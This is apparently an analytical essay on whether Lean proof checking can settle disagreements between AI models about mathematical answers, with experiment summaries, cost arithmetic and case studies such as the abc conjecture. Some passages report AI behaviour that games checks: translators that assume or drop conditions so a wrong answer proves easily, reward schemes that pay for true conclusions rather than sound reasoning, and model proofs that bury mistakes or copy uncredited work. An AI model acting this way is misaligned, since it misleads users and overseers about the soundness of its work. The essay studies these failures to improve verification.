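Credit is also in dispute. Before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this. The mathematician Olga Holtz, quoted in *No. 025* (Torres, 2026), wrote that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". A Lean proof can even obscure who deserves credit, because it may replace the disputed idea with a different one. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a note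 by a Belgian researcher, objects that OpenAI's paper lists only the company as author, so readers cannot tell where the strategy came from or what the AI agents contributed.

The difference between a true theorem and a sound argument for it matters most when developers use a proof assistant's verdicts to train or rank models by their reasoning. Suppose a translator turns every correct proof into working Lean code and also repairs 90 percent of the faulty proofs of true theorems. If a model earns one point whenever the code compiles, a correct proof earns 1 and a faulty proof of a true theorem earns 0.9 on average. Training on those scores would reward the model for reaching true conclusions but add little reward for proving them correctly. A ranking based on them would place a model whose proofs were sound almost level with one whose proofs were not. To reward the reasoning, developers would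 have to score the steps as the model wrote them, before any translator repairs them.

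## How well formal checks pick the right answer among candidates

For a user who only needs to know which of two answers is right, the important measure is how often the answer with a formal proof is correct. Researchers have mostly measured this by sampling several answers from one model, translating them into a formal language, and comparing the proved answer with the result of a majority vote.

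*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind in the proof assistant Isabelle. Google's Minerva model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a language model tried ten times to translate the problem and the proposed answer into Isabelle. Minerva then sketched a formal proof based on the written solution, and automated provers tried to fill in the small steps. The system took a vote among the solutions that passed, or among all 64 if none did.

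One problem is to find the number of dromedaries in a herd of camels and dromedaries with 180 heads and 304 humps. With c camels and d dromedaries, c + d = 180 and 2c + d = 304, so d = 56. An ordinary majority vote gave the wrong answer, but the vote among verified solutions gave the right one.

Across five problem sets, voting alone solved 61.5 percent of problems on average. Formal filtering raised this to 65.0 percent when Minerva translated the problems and to 68.2 percent when GPT-3.5 did, so a better translator nearly doubled the gain. The method helped weak solvers most. On school word problems with Minerva as translator, it raised the smallest Minerva model's score from 27.7 to 48.4 percent, but it raised the largest model's score only from 75.6 to 78.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues left out geometry and probability, which Isabelle supported poorly, so these results come from areas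 that suit the method.

### How a question becomes a statement

A proof assistant can prove an assertion but not a question. Zhou and colleagues therefore added each proposed answer to the problem as an instruction, such as "Show that it is 56", before translating it. In Lean, the earlier dispute over whether there are 12 or 14 primes below 40 can use one template for both answers:

```lean
import Mathlib

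def claim (v : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ((Finset.range 40).filter Nat.Prime).card = v
```

One model defends `claim 12` and the other `claim 14`, and a prover can work on each.

Many systems instead translate the question again for every candidate answer. A translator that sees a wrong answer may then write a statement that makes this answer easy to prove. The crudest way is to assume the answer:

```lean
theorem circular (n : ℕ) (h : n = 14) : n = 14 := h
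```

Yu and colleagues found a less obvious case in an exam problem. The task was to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, meaning each term exceeds the previous one by the same amount. The translation included this property as a hypothesis, so the theorem had a one-line proof.

A translator can also drop the part of a question that the candidate fails. Suppose two models disagree about whether the largest value of 4x − x² is 4 or 5. A faithful template has two parts:

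```lean
def isMaximum (v : ℝ) : Prop :=
  (∃ x : ℝ, 4 * x - x ^ 2 = v) ∧ ∀ x : ℝ, 4 * x - x ^ 2 ≤ v
```

A number v is the maximum of 4x − x² if the expression equals v for some x and never exceeds v. Since 4x − x² equals 4 − (x − 2)², only 4 meets both conditions. If the formal translation keeps only the second condition, 5 also passes. If it keeps only the first, 3 also passes, because the expression equals 3 at x = 1.

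*Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) translates the question into Lean once, then edits the other answers into the same statement. This saves work and compares the answers under the same conditions. The editing is sometimes awkward, because an answer such as 3√13 is written in Lean as `3 * Real.sqrt 13`, and a pair of numbers may appear in two different places.

A shared template can also expose errors in the translation. If a problem has only one answer but a prover can prove two, the translation is wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation only required a number that divides 12, so a prover could prove both 3 and 6.

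In a dispute, this test should continue after the prover finds a proof of one model's answer. The prover should also try the other model's answer, because stopping at the first accepted proof would hide the conflict. Even then, the test misses a mistranslation that has only one provable answer. For example, if the template above had said 42 instead of 40, the only provable count would be 13.

### Experiments from 2025

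*FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) brought the method to Lean, with eight candidate answers per problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it raised Mistral-7B's score from 33.8 percent with majority voting to 36.4 percent. The gains over a reward model, which is trained to score answers, were smaller, from 62.6 to 63.8 percent for one solver and from 80.8 to 81.8 percent for another. The abstract's figure of up to 8.33 percent improvement, on the AMC 23 contest, is relative. The score there rose from 30.0 to 32.5 percent, which is one more problem out of 40.

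*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks solutions step by step. GPT-4o writes a Lean claim for each step, and a prover tries up to 16 times to prove it. A small neural network then turns the pattern of successes and failures into a score. Liu and colleagues used this score, alone and together with a reward model, to choose the best of five solutions. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

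| How the solution was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 78.9 |
| Formal score alone | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| Best single reward model | 58.1 | 79.8 |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 79.8 |
| Formal score with a reward model | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| Perfect choice among the five | 70.8 | 87.8 |

The formal score alone did no better than voting for GPT-4o. Combining it with a reward model did better, but for Llama, Liu and colleagues got most of that gain by combining two reward models without Lean. The score is also weaker evidence than a verdict, because a failed proof attempt counts against a solution and can happen even when the step is correct.

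The closest experiment to a dispute between two systems is *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025). Two versions of GPT-4o answered the same machine-written questions, and Lean checked the steps of both solutions. When one passed and the other failed, Leang and colleagues used the pair to train smaller models to prefer the one that passed. Of 2,000 questions, 30 percent were dropped because they could not be translated reliably, and about 5 percent of the rest produced errors in Lean, which left about two thirds with a result.

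Leang and colleagues then checked 54 results by hand. The Lean method had classified 46 of them correctly, compared with 35 for o1-mini acting as an AI grader. According to the labels in the published table, the Lean method wrongly accepted 5 solutions and the grader 12. But those labels imply different numbers of correct solutions for what should be the same 54 cases, so they may be swapped. If they are, the figures are 3 and 7. The sample is small, and it tests one solution at a time, so it doesn't show how often the Lean method picked the right model when two models disagreed.

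In another design, Lean checks the final proofs and a person confirms that their premises and conclusions match the original problems. In 2025, instances of GPT-5 working as provers and verifiers in such a system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and about a third of 66 published number theory conjectures. These results show how many questions the system can settle, but not how well it chooses between rival answers, because there were none.

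### Results from 2026

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, found that choosing an answer proved in Lean whenever one exists, and the majority answer otherwise, can be less accurate than majority vote alone. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the solver, majority vote got 91.0 percent of MATH-500 problems right, while the rule that favored Lean proofs got 89.1 percent.

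Only 28 percent of the problems had a proof, and a manual audit judged about 43 percent of those proofs faithful to the question. The others proved something irrelevant or an identity of the form X = X. The proved answer was still right about 88 percent of the time. Many of these correct answers had proofs with little connection to the question, so they must have been right because the solver was good.

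A proof was much stronger evidence for an answer when it agreed with the vote. The chosen answer was right 96 percent of the time when the proved answers accounted for most of the solver's attempts, but only 20 percent of the time when they accounted for few. For example, if 25 of 30 attempts give 12 and the only proof is for 14, the most likely explanation is an error in translating the claim that the answer is 14 into formal language.

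With a better translator, Bourigault and colleagues could accept about 48 percent of problems at 98 percent accuracy by requiring enough of the attempts to have proofs. But formal proof adds little on problems this easy, since a rule that used only the solver's confidence, and abstained when it was low, accepted about 89 percent of problems and was right on 96.9 percent of those.

The main accuracy figures in Feng and Shi's *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* come from choosing the solver's highest-ranked answer whose statement compiles. They don't show whether that answer can be proved, since a false statement usually compiles as easily as a true one. The paper reports proof results separately, using a 7-billion-parameter prover with one attempt per answer. With Gemini 3 Pro as the solver, selecting by proof gave the right answer on 31.4 percent of MATH-500 problems and 6.7 percent of problems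 from the 2024 AIME, a harder contest. Across the experiments, about 7 percent of wrong answers received a complete proof.

Lin and colleagues used a far stronger translator, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 630 problems from MATH-500 and the AMC and AIME contests. Small models supplied eight answers to each problem, and small provers made as many as eight proof attempts. An answer that Lean accepted became the final answer, and the majority vote decided if Lean accepted none. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct with the larger of the two provers they trained.

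| Solver | Majority vote | Lean first, then majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1 | 94.7 |

Of the answers Lean accepted, 0.7 to 1.2 percent were wrong. Lean accepted the right answer for 35 to 47 percent of the problems, depending on the solver and prover. On each year's AIME, it did so for at most three of the 30 problems. The provers had at most 4 billion parameters, so the strongest systems of late 2026 would settle more problems.

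For the best solver, Lean improved the result by less than a point. Lin and colleagues explain that the problems Lean could prove were mostly ones the solver already answered consistently. The same pattern would limit Lean's usefulness in settling disputes. Two good models usually agree on easy questions, so the ones they dispute are harder than average, and success rates measured on a whole benchmark will overstate how well the method works on them.

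Lin and colleagues also tested lists with the right answer removed, as in a dispute where both sides are wrong. Letting the prover propose its own numerical answer raised the share of statements with an accepted proof from 6.6 to 22.3 percent.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a check in Lean picks the right answer when two different models disagree. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take benchmark questions with known answers, keep those on which two frontier models differ, and count how often the check picks the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer.

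### The arithmetic of a verdict

Until someone runs that experiment, a simple formula helps to show what its result would depend on. Let s be the chance that the formal statement is faithful, p the chance that a prover proves a faithful statement for the right side, and q the chance that it proves a mistranslated statement for the wrong side. If the kernel is sound, a faithful statement can't produce a wrong verdict. So the share of verdicts that are right is

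sp / (sp + (1 − s)q),

and coverage, the share of disputes that get a verdict, is sp + (1 − s)q.

If s = 0.8, p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, right verdicts make up 40 percent of all disputes and wrong ones 5 percent. Coverage is therefore 45 percent, and 89 percent of verdicts are right. These values are illustrative, though s = 0.8 is close to the rate at which Browning and colleagues' experts got their statements right before the AI audit. The table changes one value at a time.

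| Values | Verdicts that are right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8, p = 0.5, q = 0.25 | 89% | 45% |
| s raised to 0.9 | 95% | 47.5% |
| q lowered to 0.15 | 93% | 43% |
| p raised to 0.6 | 91% | 53% |
| p lowered to 0.1 | 62% | 13% |

Raising s by 0.1 improves accuracy the most, while coverage gains most from the same increase in p. The effect on accuracy follows from the odds of a right verdict, which are s/(1 − s) times p/q, or 4 times 2 (8 to 1) here. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the first factor, from 4 to 9, while raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the second by only a fifth.

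The last row shows why verdicts are less reliable on hard questions. A faithful statement of a hard problem is hard to prove, but a mistranslated one may be trivial. As p falls and q stays the same, there are fewer verdicts, and a larger share of them come from mistranslations. If the prover could not prove any faithful statement, every verdict would be wrong.

Lin and colleagues' results show this effect. They also tested three open-weight translators, giving the provers the right answer and seven wrong ones for each problem. On MATH-500, Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 50.8 percent of the statements, and proofs of two different answers for 4.7 percent. So about one in eleven of the statements with a proof was demonstrably mistranslated. On the 2025 AIME, the figures were 20.3 and 12.2 percent, or about three in five. These provers were trained to find double proofs, so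 they would expose more mistranslations than an ordinary prover, but the same provers were used on both problem sets, so the two rates can still be compared.

Comparing the 2026 experiments also suggests that s matters a great deal. Feng and Shi used a 7-billion-parameter translator. On AMC problems, their prover completed a proof for 14.5 percent of the right answers and for 8.1 percent of all candidates, most of which were wrong. A right answer was therefore only about twice as likely as a wrong one to be proved. With GPT-5.6 Sol as translator, about 99 percent of the answers Lean accepted were right. The problems, provers and numbers of attempts also differed, so the better translator may not account for the whole difference.

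The formula slightly underestimates accuracy, because a mistranslated statement can also favour the right side by luck. If a mistranslation had a 0.25 chance of favouring each side, the first row's accuracy would rise from 89 to 90 percent. This kind of luck would help explain why Bourigault and colleagues found so many right answers with unfaithful proofs. But it doesn't help a user who needs to know whether a particular proof supports the answer.

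The formula also treats q as fixed, but the two sides can lower it by using one template and discarding any verdict where the prover can also prove the other answer. They can raise s by agreeing on the statement before the search starts.

### Errors that never start a dispute

In a dispute, the proof assistant only sees questions on which the models differ, so the wrong answers they share never reach it.

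Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, and give the same wrong answer on 6 percent. Each model is then wrong on another 4 percent where the other gives a different answer, so they disagree on at most 8 percent of questions. An arbiter that settled every dispute correctly would lower the error rate from 10 percent to 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general the error rate after arbitration can't fall below the rate at which both models give the same wrong answer.

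Catching errors that models share requires checking the answers they agree on. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this during training. A model attempts a problem several times, and the most common answer goes to Lean. If Lean accepts a proof of it, the attempts that gave this answer earn a reward. If there is no proof, those attempts receive a penalty of cα(1 − α), where α is the share of attempts that gave the answer and c is a constant. This prevents the model from learning to repeat an answer merely because it is common. Chen and colleagues report that models trained this way did about as well on their first attempts as models trained with the correct answers.

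But the penalty is zero when α is 1, so if every attempt gives the same wrong answer and Lean can't prove it, training neither rewards nor corrects the mistake. To expose a shared error, someone has to run a prover on the negation of the agreed answer even though no model has objected, and the prover has to succeed.

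## What a verdict costs and which disagreements cannot get one

Running a prover on answers that nobody disputes would add a great many searches, so the effort each one takes matters. Someone has to write the formal statement, supply any definitions that Mathlib lacks, find a proof, compile it, and audit the statement. For n² + n + 41, this takes a few minutes. On harder questions, any one of the five tasks can take most of the effort.

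Mathlib already contains a one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nearly all the work of formalizing it went into the proof. The Hodge conjecture, by contrast, takes thousands of lines just to state, and nobody has a proof to check. For the classification of finite simple groups, most of the remaining work is auditing the definitions. Compiling can also be an obstacle, as Buzzard found when the Fermat proof was too large for his own computer.

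An audit takes much less work if it checks only the theorem's statement. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, also compared selected intermediate results with the papers behind them. One AI agent wrote each comparison, and a second agent challenged it against both the paper and the code. Some formalized results covered only the curves that the proof needs, and others used different definitions from the papers, but none of the differences exposed a mathematical error. People who only want to know whether the theorem is true don't need these comparisons.

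### From 20 work-years to 11 days

Formalization became much faster in 2026, when AI systems took over most of the writing. The dates and sizes below come from Hales and from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, except for the year of the Kepler proof.

| Formal proof | Year | Who wrote it | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | People | About 20 work-years | 500,000 |
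| Much of a topology textbook | 2026 | AI | Two weeks | 130,000 |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 2026 | AI | Announced about a week after the 8-dimensional case | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | AI | 11 days | 13 million |
| Vinogradov's three primes theorem | 2026 | AI | Three days | Not given |

The line counts are a poor guide to cost. Pruning removed more than half of the sphere packing proof without changing what it proves, and about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are boilerplate that a program generated. Working time is a better measure. At an assumed $100,000 per work-year, the Kepler proof's roughly 20 work-years cost about $2 million.

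Anthropic has not published a price for the Fermat proof, but reports that the successful run produced about six billion output tokens, the units of text a model writes. A commenter on Hacker News multiplied this by $50 per million tokens, the price of a comparable model, and got about $300,000, or roughly $10 for each of the proof's 29,511 theorems. This estimate leaves out input tokens and the failed attempts before the successful run. The commenter thought the total was too high because of caching, but caching only makes it cheaper for a model to reread input, which the estimate already excludes. Running a model also costs its developer less than the list price, so $300,000 is only a rough guide to what an outside customer would have paid for the output.

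In those failed attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of statements and their dependencies. Agents wrote statements and proved them in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. In a project of this size, the check can save a lot of money, because an agent can search indefinitely for a proof of a false lemma.

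The agents were bad at predicting how long things would take. On the fourth day, Claude noticed that a lemma another agent had estimated at a few days' work depended on a theorem the project had estimated at months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but the agents finished it that evening. A forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so two sides in a dispute should set a spending limit before the search starts.

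Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. By contrast, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

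All five theorems in the table already had written proofs. In many disputes between AI systems, no proof is known, so the prover has to find one.

### The price of settling an open problem

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, measured the cost of a verdict using Epoch AI's 68 open conjectures. They gave each of five AI models up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3 percent), and the other four settled none. If Astra spent its whole budget, it used $20,400, or about $10,000 per verdict. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones partly for their difficulty.

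Published successes make verdicts look cheaper than they are, because developers seldom report what they spent on failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release used $100 to $1,000 of computing, and note that the model had tried about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results reported. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result was closer to $1,000 to $11,000. Only 42 percent of the results came with complete Lean code, so the cost per formal verdict was higher still.

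### Why one side is often cheaper to prove

The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how uneven the two sides of a dispute can be. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps made of polynomials. For example, the map

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

has the inverse (u − v², v), which is also made of polynomials. The partial derivatives of F form a 2 × 2 table, whose determinant is 1 · 1 − 2y · 0 = 1. The conjecture says that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse, for any number of variables.

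The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three variables, found with Claude Fable 5. Checking it means computing nine derivatives and their determinant, then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. Lean's arithmetic routines can do this in moments, however long it took to find the map. A side defending the conjecture would have needed a proof covering every such map in any number of variables, which mathematicians had failed to find for 87 years. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-variable case, so two models that disagreed about that case still couldn't get a verdict.

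Disproofs aren't always so easy to formalize. OpenAI needed about 37,000 lines of Lean for its counterexample to Connes's conjecture, because the groups are infinite and someone has to prove that they have the required properties. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples.

It usually makes sense to look for a counterexample first. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues learned this while studying whether a space assembled from diagrams of crossing curves can always shrink to a point. They proved in about an hour that every loop in the space can shrink, then spent two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres. When they looked for a counterexample instead, they found one immediately.

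The imbalance also affects how to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose a claim about all numbers is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, the search has a 60 percent chance of finding a counterexample, and if it is true, a 10 percent chance of finding a proof. When the search finds neither, the chance that the claim is true rises from 50 percent to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a failed search can favour the side that is harder to prove.

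### Disputes without a theorem to prove

When Mathlib lacks the definitions a question needs, more money can pay for writing them. The Fermat agents wrote the definitions they were missing, and later projects can reuse them, although most of that code isn't yet ready to be added to Mathlib. Spending more doesn't help with other disputes, because they can't be stated formally.

Some disagreements that a proof assistant cannot settle are about whether a mathematical model fits the world. In a random group of 30 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 71 percent, if all 365 days are equally likely and the birthdays are independent. Lean can prove that figure from those assumptions. But if the group includes several pairs of twins, as one AI system might object, the birthdays are not independent, and no proof assistant can detect that.

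Open-ended questions are also hard to settle because someone has to judge whether a correct result is a good answer. One problem in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, was to find "a combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients. A formula can be correct and still not count as an interpretation, so specialists have to judge whether it does. Another problem was to determine the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set it had a proof only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspect that the full range goes up to 1/3. One AI system proved the inequality for two families of values and disproved it for most values above 1/3. A kernel could check each of those theorems, but someone still had to decide whether together they answered the question well enough.

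Lean is even less able to settle questions of credit, like the one about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Several AI solutions to a First Proof problem about Möbius bands closely followed an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz, down to the letters it used as labels, without crediting it for the argument. The mathematics was correct, so a formal version would have passed every check.

### The abc conjecture

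The longest-running dispute that people hope to settle with Lean concerns a claimed proof of the abc conjecture by Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6, which is smaller than c. According to the conjecture, c rarely exceeds r by much: for any exponent k greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have c larger than rᵏ.

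Mochizuki posted a proof in 2012, using a framework he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported that it fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. James Douglas Boyd, who has interviewed Mochizuki at length, describes the problem in a comment on Peter Woit's post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. IUT treats one collection of primes as if it were all the primes, and keeps the two apart by giving them different labels. Removing the labels leads immediately to a contradiction. Boyd compares this to putting the two halves of a faulty line of code on separate computers, so that neither reports an error. Mochizuki answers that Scholze and Stix simplified the theory until the important parts were gone. Kirti Joshi has since argued that both sides are wrong and that he has completed the proof, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts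 this.

In the same discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow explained that if the proof is correct, someone who understands it and knows Lean could formalize it, which would end the main controversy at once. If the proof has a gap that nobody can repair, failed attempts to formalize it may never establish this, because Mochizuki could blame each failure on the people attempting it or on Lean. Only a disproof of the abc conjecture itself would formally refute his claim to have a proof, and Chow doubts that anyone believes one exists.

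A proof assistant is therefore much better for confirming a good argument than for exposing a bad one. The same problem arises when one AI system claims that a long, vague argument proves a theorem and another calls the argument empty. Unless the theorem is false, the critic cannot refute any step until its author has stated it exactly.

Chow saw no sign at the time that anyone on Mochizuki's side wanted to formalize the proof. That has changed. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, reports joint work with several colleagues, including skeletal Lean code for the disputed passage to Corollary 3.12. He presents Lean as a tool for communication, where most people value it for verification. Skeletal code can serve that purpose without proving anything, as a simple example shows:

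```lean
theorem skeleton (Start Finish : Prop)
    (disputed : Start → Finish) (h : Start) : Finish :=
  disputed h
```

Lean accepts this because the disputed step is one of the hypotheses. The code gives no reason to believe the step, but it makes both sides state it explicitly, and they can continue the argument from there.

A separate effort, Project LANA, is trying to verify IUT without taking a side. Work began in the autumn of 2023, and the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan presented the project publicly on 31 March 2026. The center's *“Project LANA” Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project's latest assessment, accompanied an interim report in July and reports that many members still can't follow the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. The IUT papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of a certain volume should be equivalent, or why one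 of several possible outputs should match the original data. The project continues to suspend judgment. It doesn't rule out a gap, but says the difficulty may lie in its members' own understanding. It still has to state the disputed points in a form that someone could translate into Lean.

After nearly three years the project has no formal verdict, while agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Fermat agents followed a 1995 exposition that specialists understood and accepted, and nothing comparable exists for IUT. Chow suggested that several million dollars might settle the matter, either by producing a proof or by making the failure obvious even to outsiders. At 2026 prices that sum would pay for an enormous amount of proof search. It would do less to establish a failure, because Mochizuki could still answer that the AI had misunderstood the theory.

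### What an expert jury can do

Disputes that Lean can't settle usually go to people, and First Proof gives the best recent evidence on how well that works. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He complains that the models hide crucial mistakes deep in tedious calculations and overstate the theorems they cite. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

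*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 expert referees graded 39 anonymous solutions from four AI systems in the second round, held in June. On a problem in computability theory about whether a certain kind of structure exists, three systems answered yes and one answered no. The referees accepted the three positive solutions, subject to minor revisions, and rejected the fourth because its conclusion was false. To settle the question in Lean, someone would first have had to formalize several specialized definitions.

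The referees also noticed that AI solutions tended to spell out the routine parts and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". This makes a wrong proof slow to read, since most of it is correct. In one rejected solution, the referees found a false lemma and gave an explicit counterexample. Juries and proof assistants can work well together on an error like that, because an expert can spot the suspicious lemma and Lean can then check the counterexample, so the other side doesn't have to trust the expert's word.

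The latest round appeared on 14 October 2026. It tested five systems on ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. About 30 referees graded the solutions double blind, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Two or three referees judged the correctness of each submission on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*). The table combines the results with the costs that First Proof (2026) published.

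| System | Correct, out of 10 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | 4 | Not in the announcement |
| Siege | 3 | Not in the announcement |
| Humanize | 0 | About $2,000 |

ProofCouncil calls Astra and other models many times and has them check the work. It solved two more problems than Astra alone, at about 50 times the cost. For each of the ten problems, at least one system found a correct solution, but a user with all five sets of answers would still have needed the referees to identify it.

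The negative scores were meant to discourage wrong answers, which take up referees' time. On a scale from −1 to 1, if a solution is expected to be either perfect or worthless, a system should submit it only when the estimated chance that it is perfect is above 50 percent. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, saved the referees some reading by declining five problems, but its answers were still unreliable, since only three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling this round's results with the previous round's, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

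Siege's five refusals left 45 submissions. The 30 referees met for two days, which is 60 expert-days, or about one and a third days per submission. At an assumed $1,500 a day, judging one solution costs $2,000, far more than the $3.60 Astra spent on average to write one. The $2,000 estimate may be too low, since it leaves out the organizers' time and any reading outside the meeting.

### Which method to try first

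Suppose a formal attempt costs a, an expert judgment costs E, and the attempt has a chance c of reaching a verdict. Trying Lean first, and paying an expert only if it fails, costs on average

a + (1 − c)E.

Going straight to the expert costs E, so trying Lean first saves money when cE is greater than a. With illustrative values of a = $300, E = $2,000 and c = 0.45, trying Lean first costs $1,400 on average, which saves $600 per dispute. The saving is very sensitive to the coverage, c. At the 3 percent that Astra achieved on open Erdős problems, a $300 attempt would save only $60 of an expert's time on average, and would pay for itself only if the expert cost more than $10,000.

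The same reasoning applies to other methods. If the methods work independently, the cheapest order runs from highest to lowest coverage per dollar. A short program that looks for a counterexample might cost $1 and settle 10 percent of disputes, or 0.1 disputes per dollar. The Lean attempt above settles 0.0015 per dollar, and an expert who always reaches a verdict settles 0.0005. So the program should run first, then Lean, then the expert.

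In practice the methods aren't independent, because the disputes Lean can settle tend to be the easy ones. The saving depends on what an expert would have charged for those disputes. If the fee is $800 instead of $2,000, the expected saving in expert fees falls from $900 to $360, only slightly more than the $300 cost of the attempt.

Wrong verdicts change the calculation more. Let w be the share of Lean verdicts that are wrong, v the share of expert verdicts that are wrong, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Lean should then go first when

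c(E − (w − v)L) > a.

In the earlier example, 89 percent of verdicts were right, so w = 0.11. If experts are wrong 5 percent of the time and a mistake costs $10,000, trying Lean first still saves $330 on average. If a mistake costs $30,000, it loses $210 on average. The two approaches break even when a mistake costs about $22,000.

Most of the wrong verdicts would come from mistranslated statements, which is a reason to pay for an audit. Suppose $200 of careful reading reduces w to 5 percent, the same as for the expert. The attempt now costs $500, and Lean saves $400 per dispute however large the loss from a mistake. With these numbers, the audit is worth paying for if a wrong verdict would cost more than about $7,400.

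Some disputes should still go to a person first. If the models disagree about what a question means or whether an idea is new, money spent on a proof search is wasted because the search can't settle the dispute. Short proofs should also go to a person first. If a specialist can read the disputed proof in 15 minutes for $50, a $300 attempt to formalize it can't save money even if it always succeeds.
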